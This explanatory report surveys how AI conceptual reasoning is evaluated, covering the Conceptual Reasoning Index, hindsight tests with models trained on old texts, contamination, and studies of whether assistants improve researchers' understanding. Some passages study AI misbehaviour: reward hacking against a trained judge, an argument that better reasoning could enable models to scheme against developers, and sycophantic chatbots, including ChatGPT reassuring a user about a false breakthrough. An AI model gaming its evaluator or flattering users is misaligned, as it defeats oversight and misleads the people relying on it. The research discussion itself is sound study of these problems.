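### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team added two more tests and combined all three into a single score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the score, which is a joint project of Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

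DTBench tests decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Many of its questions resemble Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about what you will receive. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. So the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

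In Newcomb's problem, many philosophers would take both boxes, because the money is either there or not by the time you choose. But they agree about what evidential decision theory recommends, so a question about what the theory recommends has a correct answer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing would score 40%. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, such as whether the model itself would recommend taking one box, and don't count towards the score.

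ACCoRD, the other new test, measures whether a model's views on conceptual issues are logically consistent. For example, a model should not rate claim A as less probable than claims A and B together. The testers ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B, then check whether the answers satisfy this constraint. ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints, which models generated and an automated process checked. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers also checked themselves.

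| Test | Weight in the index | Best realistic score |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | about 100 |

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The ceiling for LMCA is about 85, not 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

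On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models have probably passed it. The team loosely estimated that LMCA would start to reach its ceiling in about a year. DTBench was already close to its ceiling, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of the questions correctly. Fable 5 still scored lower than Opus 5 on the overall index, so near-perfect accuracy on decision theory questions didn't make it the best judge of arguments.

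The LMCA part of the index is not comparable with the ranking errors from 2025. According to Epoch AI, it is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation pools critiques of different positions, while the ranking error compared only critiques of the same position. A judge can therefore score higher by noticing that critiques of a certain kind of position tend to be weak, even if it is no better at comparing two critiques of the same position.

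### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model can be perfectly consistent even when its answers are false. *BaRDa* (2023), an earlier dataset, takes the inferences whose premises a model rates as true and measures consistency as the share whose conclusions it also rates as true. A model that accepts the premises that all fish have scales and that whales are fish gets full marks for concluding that whales have scales. A model could also satisfy the constraint about A and B by answering 50% to every question.

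Cooper and colleagues make a more modest claim for ACCoRD. They argue that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, nobody should trust its reasoning on those questions by default. That is reasonable, and it makes consistency useful for finding bad judges. However, the consistency score can raise the index as well as lower it, so a model can also increase its total by being consistently mistaken.

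In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld tested whether consistent models are also better judges. He had models reword 398 LMCA critiques, approved each rewording by hand, and measured how much each judge's average score changed between versions. He divided this change by how much the judge's scores varied overall, so that a judge couldn't look consistent by giving everything the same score.

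Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error on LMCA was 0.38. Adding one extremely inconsistent model lowered it to 0.19, which chance could explain. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, but its error in the 2025 ranking was 0.173, the same as for random scores.

A more useful question is whether making a given model more consistent also makes it a better judge. Oesterheld tried 116 combinations of prompts and settings on GPT-5 Nano and found a statistically significant correlation of 0.24 between consistency and quality of judgment. Across 105 versions of Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03 and not significant. Consistency therefore seems slightly informative, at least for one small model. These results are about rewordings rather than the logical constraints in ACCoRD, which might be more or less informative.

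Consistency doesn't always improve as models get larger. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), larger models from three families often did worse than smaller ones on some logical constraints. One such constraint was that a broad claim should be at least as probable as a more specific claim that implies it.

### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate LMCA critiques without writing out any reasoning. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, the rating is 7. Training moved the probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's score. This penalized near misses only lightly, but it penalized a mixture of 0 and 9 heavily even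 when the average was close to the expert's score.

The untrained model tended to score bad critiques too highly, especially those written by other models. In one set of critiques held back from training, the researchers looked at those the expert had scored 0.1 or below.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before | Scored 0.9 or above after |
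|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken fluency and confidence for quality. But Cooper and colleagues also deliberately included some model-written critiques that LLM judges had overrated, which may have contributed to the result. The groups were also small, with about 17 critiques in one and 4 in the other.

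Training reduced the ranking error on all five splits of the data and closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. When the researchers later trained on one split for twelve passes through the data instead of three, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053. A few hundred expert ratings were enough to make a much better judge, at least by those experts' standard.

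The judge may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique instead of assessing its argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge that could only distinguish their writing styles might do quite well. The human raters had the same clue, since it was often obvious to them when a model had written a critique, even though the source was hidden.

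To test this, the researchers had the trained judge rate reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it had not simply memorised the wording. They acknowledge that it could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. For example, a reworded critique may still be unusually long or make its points in a telltale order. A stronger check would make a small edit to a good critique so that it keeps its style but attacks the wrong premise, as in the case of Aunt Dahlia.

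The researchers hope to eventually train models to write arguments that such a judge rates highly. They expect *reward hacking* to be a major problem, where the models learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The low ranking error doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on critiques that nobody wrote to fool this judge.

Some people oppose the goal of improving models' conceptual reasoning. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are safe largely because they are weak at this kind of reasoning, which stops slightly misaligned models from becoming coherent schemers against their developers. Supporters of the work expect it to help safety research more than it helps scheming. The two sides disagree about whether to improve conceptual reasoning, but they could use the same tests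 to measure it.

### Whose judgment the ratings record

In the August 2026 version, Cooper had still rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. An LMCA score therefore largely measures how well a model predicts one researcher's opinion. The team replies that other people, rating independently, came closer to Cooper's ratings than any model did, so the ratings can't be purely personal. They also planned to have a second person rate more of the critiques.

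That reply addresses the raters' individual quirks but not their shared ones. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner, who rated the whole validation set, all work at Redwood Research. They have discussed arguments with each other for many hours, and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. If they all overrate objections that contain a probability calculation, their ratings will agree, and models that also overrate such objections will score well. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

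An outside panel could test whether the ratings depend on the raters' shared background. Rating the 52 validation critiques would take a philosopher perhaps only ten hours at the usual pace, and the panel could include a theologian, a political theorist and someone who sees no value in decision theory. If the panel matched Cooper's first ratings about as well as Cooper's colleagues did, the worry about a shared background would mostly disappear. If the panelists disagreed on religion and politics but agreed on logic, evaluators would know which scores to trust.

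The revisions may favour the models, because Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best LLM judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it finds only the mistakes that the models didn't share. If Cooper and the models were all wrong about a critique, nobody had a reason to look again, and the models got credit for agreeing. The dataset keeps the original ratings, so anyone with access can check how much difference the revisions make.

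Experts' standards can also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years as they assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed what generative AI could do. As they came to recognise its formal competence, they also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what to look for, or they may have kept changing their criteria. The sample was small, and the philosophers were considering a broader question than whether a particular objection succeeds. LMCA's rubric should limit this sort of drift, because raters judge how far a critique refutes a position, not whether it is real philosophy.

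### From objections to concepts

The index measures how well models judge objections, but a researcher with a confused question may need a new distinction or definition. Some of these can take the form of an objection. Suppose the position is that rain in Paris confirms that the moon is made of cheese. Carnap's distinction between two meanings of "confirm" is then an excellent critique. It identifies the step that fails, so it would score highly for both centrality and strength. Turing's definition of a computable procedure is harder to frame as an objection. Its main value was making a new proof possible, and the rubric has no dimension for that.

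Cooper and colleagues also have a way to test how well models write arguments, though it doesn't yet count towards the index. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another scores it using the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings. They report that these scores are fairly accurate. Writing critiques is closer to what an assistant does for a researcher, but the output is still an objection to somebody else's view.

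An evaluator could adapt the method by treating a proposed definition as the position and grading the objections to it. A good objection to the formula *U* = *aC* + *bI* + *cT* would show that changing the weights changes which of two systems counts as understanding more. It would help a researcher who had mistakenly accepted the formula.

But ranking definitions by how well they survive objections would be a mistake, because it would favor vague ones. The proposal that a student understands a topic in algebra if they can solve 80% of a set of unfamiliar problems is open to strong objections because it is definite, while "understanding involves coherence" is open to hardly any. LMCA's rubric would make this worse. When a position is ambiguous, raters must give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. That is fair to the critic, but it would reward an assistant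 for being vague.

A better test of a new distinction might start from the raters' disagreements, since most of the large ones came from reading the same text in different ways. An evaluator could ask an assistant to separate the possible meanings of one of these texts. New raters would then independently score the critique under each meaning. If they agreed much more closely than raters who had only the original text, the distinction would have reduced the ambiguity. The evaluator would also have to check that the original raters recognised the assistant's meanings, because new raters could easily agree on scores under a meaning that no original rater had in mind.

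## Can past discoveries and later events serve as an answer key?

A *hindsight test* hides a known later result from a model and checks whether the model reaches it. For example, an evaluator could in principle give an AI system only what people knew in 1750 and check whether it distinguishes heat from temperature, a distinction nobody could look up then but any introductory physics textbook now explains. An evaluator can also collect a model's proposals now and compare them with what researchers publish later, or wait to see whether a theory's predictions come true. Someone still has to judge whether the model's answer matches what happened, but that is usually easier than judging an idea on its own.

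### Removing the answer from a paper

The simplest hindsight tests use recent papers. *FrontierScience Bench* (Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) deleted the methods from 88 machine-learning papers and asked four models to supply them. LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the original. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged between 3 and 3.5.

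In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave newer models much less information. For each of 643 papers in six sciences, a model saw only the titles and abstracts of earlier works that the paper cited, and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's central idea. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, matching with 13.3% of its hypotheses on average. When four models reviewed each other's hypotheses and a tournament chose five out of 20, the match rate rose to 36.0%, though some of that gain may come from having more candidates. The match rate also depends on the judge, since Claude and GPT accepted matches more readily than two Chinese models did.

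### The 1911 proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

General relativity is a convenient target because it makes exact predictions. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and a first calculation of how gravity bends light, so the model could build on both. But that calculation gave a deflection of about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) for starlight passing the edge of the Sun, and the finished theory gives about 1.75. A model that only repeated the 1911 paper would get the wrong number.

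Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, suggests a similar test with special relativity and a cutoff of 1905. He doubts that current models would pass, because they recombine what they have read, while Einstein had to abandon the existing concepts of space and time. Running the test would be a good way to check this prediction. The line between recombining and abandoning is also less clear than it sounds, because Einstein kept Maxwell's equations and the old principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and gave up absolute time to reconcile them.

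### Models trained on old texts

Several teams have trained language models only on historical texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

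Talkie was not trained on text about digital computers, so Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. It sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This takes some understanding of how to reverse an operation, but it is far easier than discovering general relativity.

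These models are also weak at ordinary science questions. On an easy set of school-level questions, Luo and colleagues report 43.3% for TypewriterLM and 55.8% for talkie, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. Guessing would score about 25%. If one of these models failed to derive general relativity, we would learn little about whether a stronger model could.

Poor transcription is part of the problem. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on machine-read scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The team also estimated that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

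They suggest testing such models on later discoveries, including Turing's *On Computable Numbers*. Turing's paper would be a better test case than relativity for evaluating conceptual work, because no experiment can establish that his definition captures what people meant by an effective procedure.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared what AI agents proposed with what whole research communities later published. It limited the literature to work from before 2026 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). Agents running on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The answer key was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

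Some agents were told only which area they were working in. Others received a topic, a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, or access to proposals by earlier agents.

The benchmark measures agreement in both reading and ideas. For reading, it uses the share of cited papers that two documents have in common. If one cites 20 papers and another cites 30, with 10 in both, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. For ideas, an LLM judge compares summaries of the contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Agreement on something rare counts for more:

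weight = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that element. Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28.3% matched on the problem and 4.0% on the approach, which gives weights of about 1.8 and 4.6.

The human level is how well the 2026 papers matched each other. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either measure. The table shows the share of human papers in machine-learning systems that had a match on each element, for two of the models when given topics.

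| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

More information about the area hardly helped. Zhong and colleagues also had two models write more proposals, increasing the number from 300 to the number of human papers, but the match rates levelled off well below the human level.

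The comparison favours people in one respect, because an author writing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring and the agents could not. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so the strongest models might do better.

A proposal that matches no later paper may still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 192 documents from 0 to 100 without knowing their source. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers.

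| Document | Presentation | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers with an AI match | 60.4 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| AI proposals with a human match | 58.7 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| 2026 papers without a match | 64.6 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| AI proposals without a match | 57.6 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The reviewers thought the unmatched AI proposals least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably true of most of them. But the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same, and reviewers may expect an approach to fail because nobody in their field uses it.

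Matching is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, got by far the lowest overall ratings but matched the most human ideas, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match.

### Checking a theory's predictions

An evaluator can check the predictions of a model's theory without asking whether anyone else had the same idea. Jansen, Clark and colleagues did this in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) with Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Theorizer reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes laws, such as "X causes Y", and the conditions under which they should hold. It produced 2,856 theories about AI, most with one or two laws.

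The system could use papers published up to June 2025, and Jansen and colleagues checked its laws against papers from the following six months. For each law, an LLM wrote about five predictions and specified what experiment would test them. It then classified the later papers as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or providing no evidence. Among the papers that provide evidence, *precision* is the share that support a prediction, so three supporting papers and one contradicting paper give 0.75. The researchers compared laws based on retrieved papers with laws that the model wrote from memory.

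| Theorizer's goal | Basis for the laws | Precision | Laws with at least one relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | memory | 0.88 | 45% |
| Accuracy | retrieved papers | 0.90 | 51% |
| Novelty | memory | 0.34 | 4% |
| Novelty | retrieved papers | 0.61 | 16% |

The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because researchers often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contradictory evidence hard to find, and because a law can score well by predicting what everybody already expects. Experts could make predictions without seeing the law as a useful control, since a law that clarifies something should let people predict results they would otherwise get wrong. The 0.34 rests on only 34 laws, because hardly any later papers tested the novel ones.

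Evaluators can also check whether researchers take up an idea, which is close to Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. *Proof of Time* grades models' judgments of scientific ideas against later citations, awards and changes in what researchers work on. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers will collect citations. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research taste.

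### Heat and temperature

Separating heat from temperature was a conceptual contribution with consequences that anyone can test. In the early eighteenth century, people had good thermometers but often treated the reading as a measure of how much heat a body contained. Herman Boerhaave's chemistry textbook of 1732 reported an experiment in which Daniel Fahrenheit mixed water and mercury at different temperatures. The results fitted neither Boerhaave's view that heat spread through bodies in proportion to their volume nor the competing view that it depended on their weight.

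Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black found the explanation. In his example, water at 100°F mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150°F settles at 120°F, so the mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by only 20. If all the heat that left the mercury entered the water, mercury must need only two-thirds as much heat as the same volume of water to warm by one degree. The amount of heat needed to warm something by one degree is now called its heat capacity.

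A hindsight test would use a model trained on texts up to 1759, including Boerhaave's book and Georg Richmann's 1750 rule for mixing portions of the same liquid. The evaluator would have to remove later editions and editors' notes. Much of the relevant work is in Latin, so English texts would not be enough. There may also be too little text to train a capable model. The corpus that Luo and colleagues built starts in 1700, but most of it comes from the nineteenth century.

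The evaluator would then ask why mixtures of different liquids do not reach the thermometer readings that the existing rules predict. To count as drawing the distinction, an answer would have to separate the thermometer reading, which becomes equal throughout the mixture, from a conserved quantity that passes between the liquids. It would also have to state that the same amount of this quantity changes the reading more in some substances than in others. The model would not need Black's vocabulary or the modern view that heat is a form of energy transfer. Many of Black's contemporaries thought heat was a fluid, and treating it as a conserved fluid gives the same predictions for these mixtures.

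Those predictions follow from a short formula, where *V* is the volume of each liquid, *c* is its heat capacity per unit of volume and *T* is its starting temperature:

final temperature = (*V*₁*c*₁*T*₁ + *V*₂*c*₂*T*₂) / (*V*₁*c*₁ + *V*₂*c*₂)

The first mixture in the table gives mercury a *c* of 2/3, taking water as 1. The model should then predict the other two.

| Mixture | Heat follows volume | Heat follows weight | Black's distinction |
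|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volumes, water at 100°F, mercury at 150°F | 125°F | 147°F | 120°F (given) |
| Equal volumes, mercury at 100°F, water at 150°F | 125°F | 103°F | 130°F |
| Two parts water at 100°F, three parts mercury at 150°F | 130°F | 148°F | 125°F |

A model might pass this test by inventing a correction factor for mixtures of water and mercury. To rule that out, the evaluator could add a third liquid. Suppose a measurement with water shows that some oil has a *c* of 1/2. Because heat capacity belongs to each substance separately, the distinction then predicts that equal volumes of the oil at 100°F and mercury at 150°F will settle at about 129°F, although nobody has mixed those two. A correction factor for each pair of liquids can't predict this.

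Melting is another test, because ice can absorb heat without getting warmer. Suppose the model learns that a pound of ice at 32°F just melts in a pound of water at 176°F, leaving two pounds of water at 32°F. It should then predict that adding the same amount of ice to two pounds of the hot water would leave all the water at about 80°F.

The evaluator should rerun these experiments rather than rely on old figures. With modern values, Black's first mixture would settle at about 116°F, not 120°F. New measurements would also give numbers that appear in no historical text, so the model could not pass by repeating Fahrenheit's results from memory.

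To check that the distinction itself helps, the evaluator could give a second copy of the model the proposed explanation and one measurement, and give a third copy only the measurement. If the second copy predicts new mixtures better than the third, the explanation has made the problem easier to work on. An explanation that called warmth "a harmony of fire, density and receptivity" would presumably not help. The same comparison could work for a definition of fairness, but the copies would have to predict verdicts on disputed cases, and no measurement could show which verdicts were right.

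### Contamination and hints

A modern model has been trained on thousands of explanations of heat and temperature, so it could pass the test from memory even if the prompt leaves out the answer. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms. This makes a discovery harder to recognise, but a model that knows the physics could still recognise it from a description such as "two quantities, one of them conserved".

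Checks for contamination tend to be weak. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and found that none could describe any of the papers, but it notes that a model could still remember a paper's method without recognising its title. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents had no consistent advantage on papers published before their models' training cutoffs, but the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate. Chen and colleagues got a match rate of 31.1% on papers that appeared after every model's cutoff, compared with 36.0% overall, so memory probably doesn't explain most of their result.

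Training only on old texts is a stronger safeguard, but later information still gets in through misdated texts and modern footnotes. An earlier version of talkie, whose training texts were supposed to end in 1930, had information about Franklin Roosevelt being president in 1936, and the later version had information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to help train talkie to hold a conversation, which gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in historical source passages.

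Both teams checked their cutoffs by measuring how well their models predicted descriptions of historical events, and the predictions were worse for events after the cutoff. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports a similar decline in other models of old text whose training did not stop in 1840. One of those models had been trained on a collection that included the chronicle used for the test.

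The surest remedy is to use results that don't exist yet. Zhong and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that compares new proposals with papers published later, and Kirgis and colleagues had authors grade agents on questions from their own unpublished papers.

Hints in the question are a separate problem, because they can reveal the answer to a model that doesn't already know it. Asking for "the difference between heat and temperature" reveals that the two differ. A paper's reference list is also a hint, since the authors chose those works with their idea in mind. *GIANTS* (2026) narrows the search further by giving a model two earlier papers and asking for the insight that a later paper built on them. Li and colleagues checked their edited papers twice by hand but still warn that clues to the methods may remain.

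An evaluator can measure the effect of a hint by running the test with and without it. One version of the heat test could describe the mercury puzzle, and another could supply only Boerhaave's textbook and ask what in it is confused. The evaluator could also include puzzles that no new distinction would solve, such as one caused by a faulty thermometer, to catch a model that proposes a distinction every time.

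### Good ideas that do not match

Researchers often have several ways to make progress on the same question. If an evaluator in 1937 had used Church's lambda calculus as the answer key for the decision problem, a model that invented Turing machines might have failed, because the two definitions of computability look nothing alike. One problem in IdeaTaste was how to reduce the time a large model spends loading its specialised parts, called experts. The human researchers trained the model to reuse experts it had recently loaded. An AI proposed predicting which experts the model would need and loading them early. This counted as a different approach, although it might also work.

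When a past discovery serves as the answer key, evaluators can largely avoid rejecting valid alternatives by grading whether an answer solves the problem instead of how closely it resembles the original solution. Any account of heat that predicts the temperatures of mixtures should pass, and so should any definition of an effective procedure that settles the decision problem.

Ideas that nobody pursued are harder to grade. Most of Theorizer's novel laws had no relevant test within six months. Jansen and colleagues rightly leave untested predictions out of precision instead of counting them as failures, and they report separately how many laws had evidence. An evaluator with more money could run experiments on a random sample of the untested laws. For conceptual proposals, experts could spend a few hours applying each idea in the sample to disputed cases. This costs much more than counting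 matches, but without it a model gets credit only for ideas that people were going to have anyway.

### Fashion and delay

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. A count of supporters in 1770 would have put phlogiston far ahead of Black's distinction. Black taught his ideas in lectures that weren't printed until 1803, after his death, so an evaluator counting citations would have found very few for decades.

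Comparing papers of the same age and subject removes some of the effect of fashion. Counting uses instead of mentions also helps, because many papers cite a popular framework in their introduction and never use it in their argument. A later paper uses a definition if its argument would fail without it, which a reader can check. Phlogiston would still have scored well by this measure for a while, since chemists built arguments on it, so uptake is better evidence that an idea is workable than that it is right.

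Little can be done about delay. Windows of six or eight months suit machine learning, where researchers publish quickly, but they are far too short for most philosophy. Using past discoveries avoids the wait but introduces contamination. Evaluators can still look for early signs. Within about two years of explaining the mercury experiment, for example, Black was measuring the heat that melting ice absorbs, a quantity that makes no sense if heat and temperature are the same thing.

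## How can one tell whether an assistant improved the researcher's understanding?

An assistant can produce a good definition without improving the researcher's understanding. The researcher may copy it into a paper and still misjudge whether it applies to the next case. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to test the researcher, preferably after taking the assistant away.

People are poor judges of how well they understand something, so researchers' own reports of whether the assistant helped may not be reliable, although they would be much easier to collect than the results of testing the researchers' understanding.

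### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, and later rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They usually notice when they don't know a fact, such as the capital of Peru, but can easily overlook a missing step in an explanation.

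*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) mentions recent views that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in overestimating their own understanding. AI could make this problem worse, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests.

It is better to grade the explanation itself than to use the fall in ratings to measure how much someone had overestimated their understanding. The fall partly reflects a general loss of confidence. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms.

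People can also overestimate their understanding when the explanation comes from a machine. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour. They felt they understood the system but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 participants at European universities learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one of three versions designed to make them think harder. People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding highly but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most. The participants were students learning established material, so the result may not carry over to researchers with an open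 question, but it shows that self-ratings can badly mislead someone choosing between assistants.

Researchers still use such ratings as a main result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by an LLM significantly raised people's trust in an AI system and their perceived understanding of its decisions. Those ratings can't show whether people understood the decisions any better.

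### Feeling faster

Software developers have similarly misjudged how AI affects the time their work takes. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

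The slowdown did not recur in a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

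People may still overestimate how much AI helps them, even if it no longer slows them down. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed might increase more than value if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour but the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, but the survey doesn't show whether their estimates were the most accurate.

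Practice with AI doesn't necessarily correct people's misjudgment of how much time it saves. In three experiments with 2,691 people, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that AI saved no time on simple tasks, and that people who had just used it became worse at judging how much time it saved.

These studies measured speed, not understanding. Self-reports about conceptual progress are probably even less reliable than self-reports about speed, because people can time their work but have no comparable way to measure their understanding.

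The largest recent claims about AI's benefits to scientists also rest on self-report. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that AI saves scientists an average of nearly seven hours a week, based on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

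Even an accurate count of the hours an assistant saved would be hard to interpret on a conceptual question, because a researcher who spends an afternoon working out why two definitions conflict may learn more than one who gets the answer in a minute.

Usage logs don't rely on researchers' memory, which can be faulty. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. But a scientist who asks nothing further may have believed the answer without understanding it.

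### Agreement and false breakthroughs

A sycophantic assistant can make this worse by supporting whatever the researcher already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a task in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Suppose you see 2, 4, 6 and guess that the numbers have to go up by two. An agreeable chatbot might offer 10, 12, 14 as another example, which fits your guess and makes you more confident. If it had offered 8, 2, 40, you would have known you were wrong.

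People whose chatbot confirmed their guesses about the rule became 9.5 points more confident on average, while those whose chatbot gave disconfirming feedback became 20.6 points less confident. Confirmation also made people less likely to find the rule. An ordinary GPT model, not told to flatter anyone, raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was statistically equivalent to the increase from deliberate confirmation. In the example of 10, 12, 14, the chatbot states nothing false, so fact-checking it would not reveal the problem.

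Over weeks of conversation, an assistant can seriously mislead a user. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described how Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him. He changed his mind after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly not real.

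By then such cases were common enough for a blogger to write a guide for people in this position. eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, lists some warning signs. The conversation has been long, the user has never published in the field, and the theory has its own new terminology, often with words such as "recursive" or "coherence". The guide recommends several checks:

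- Show the work to a model that has no memory of the earlier conversations, without revealing whose work it is.
- Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
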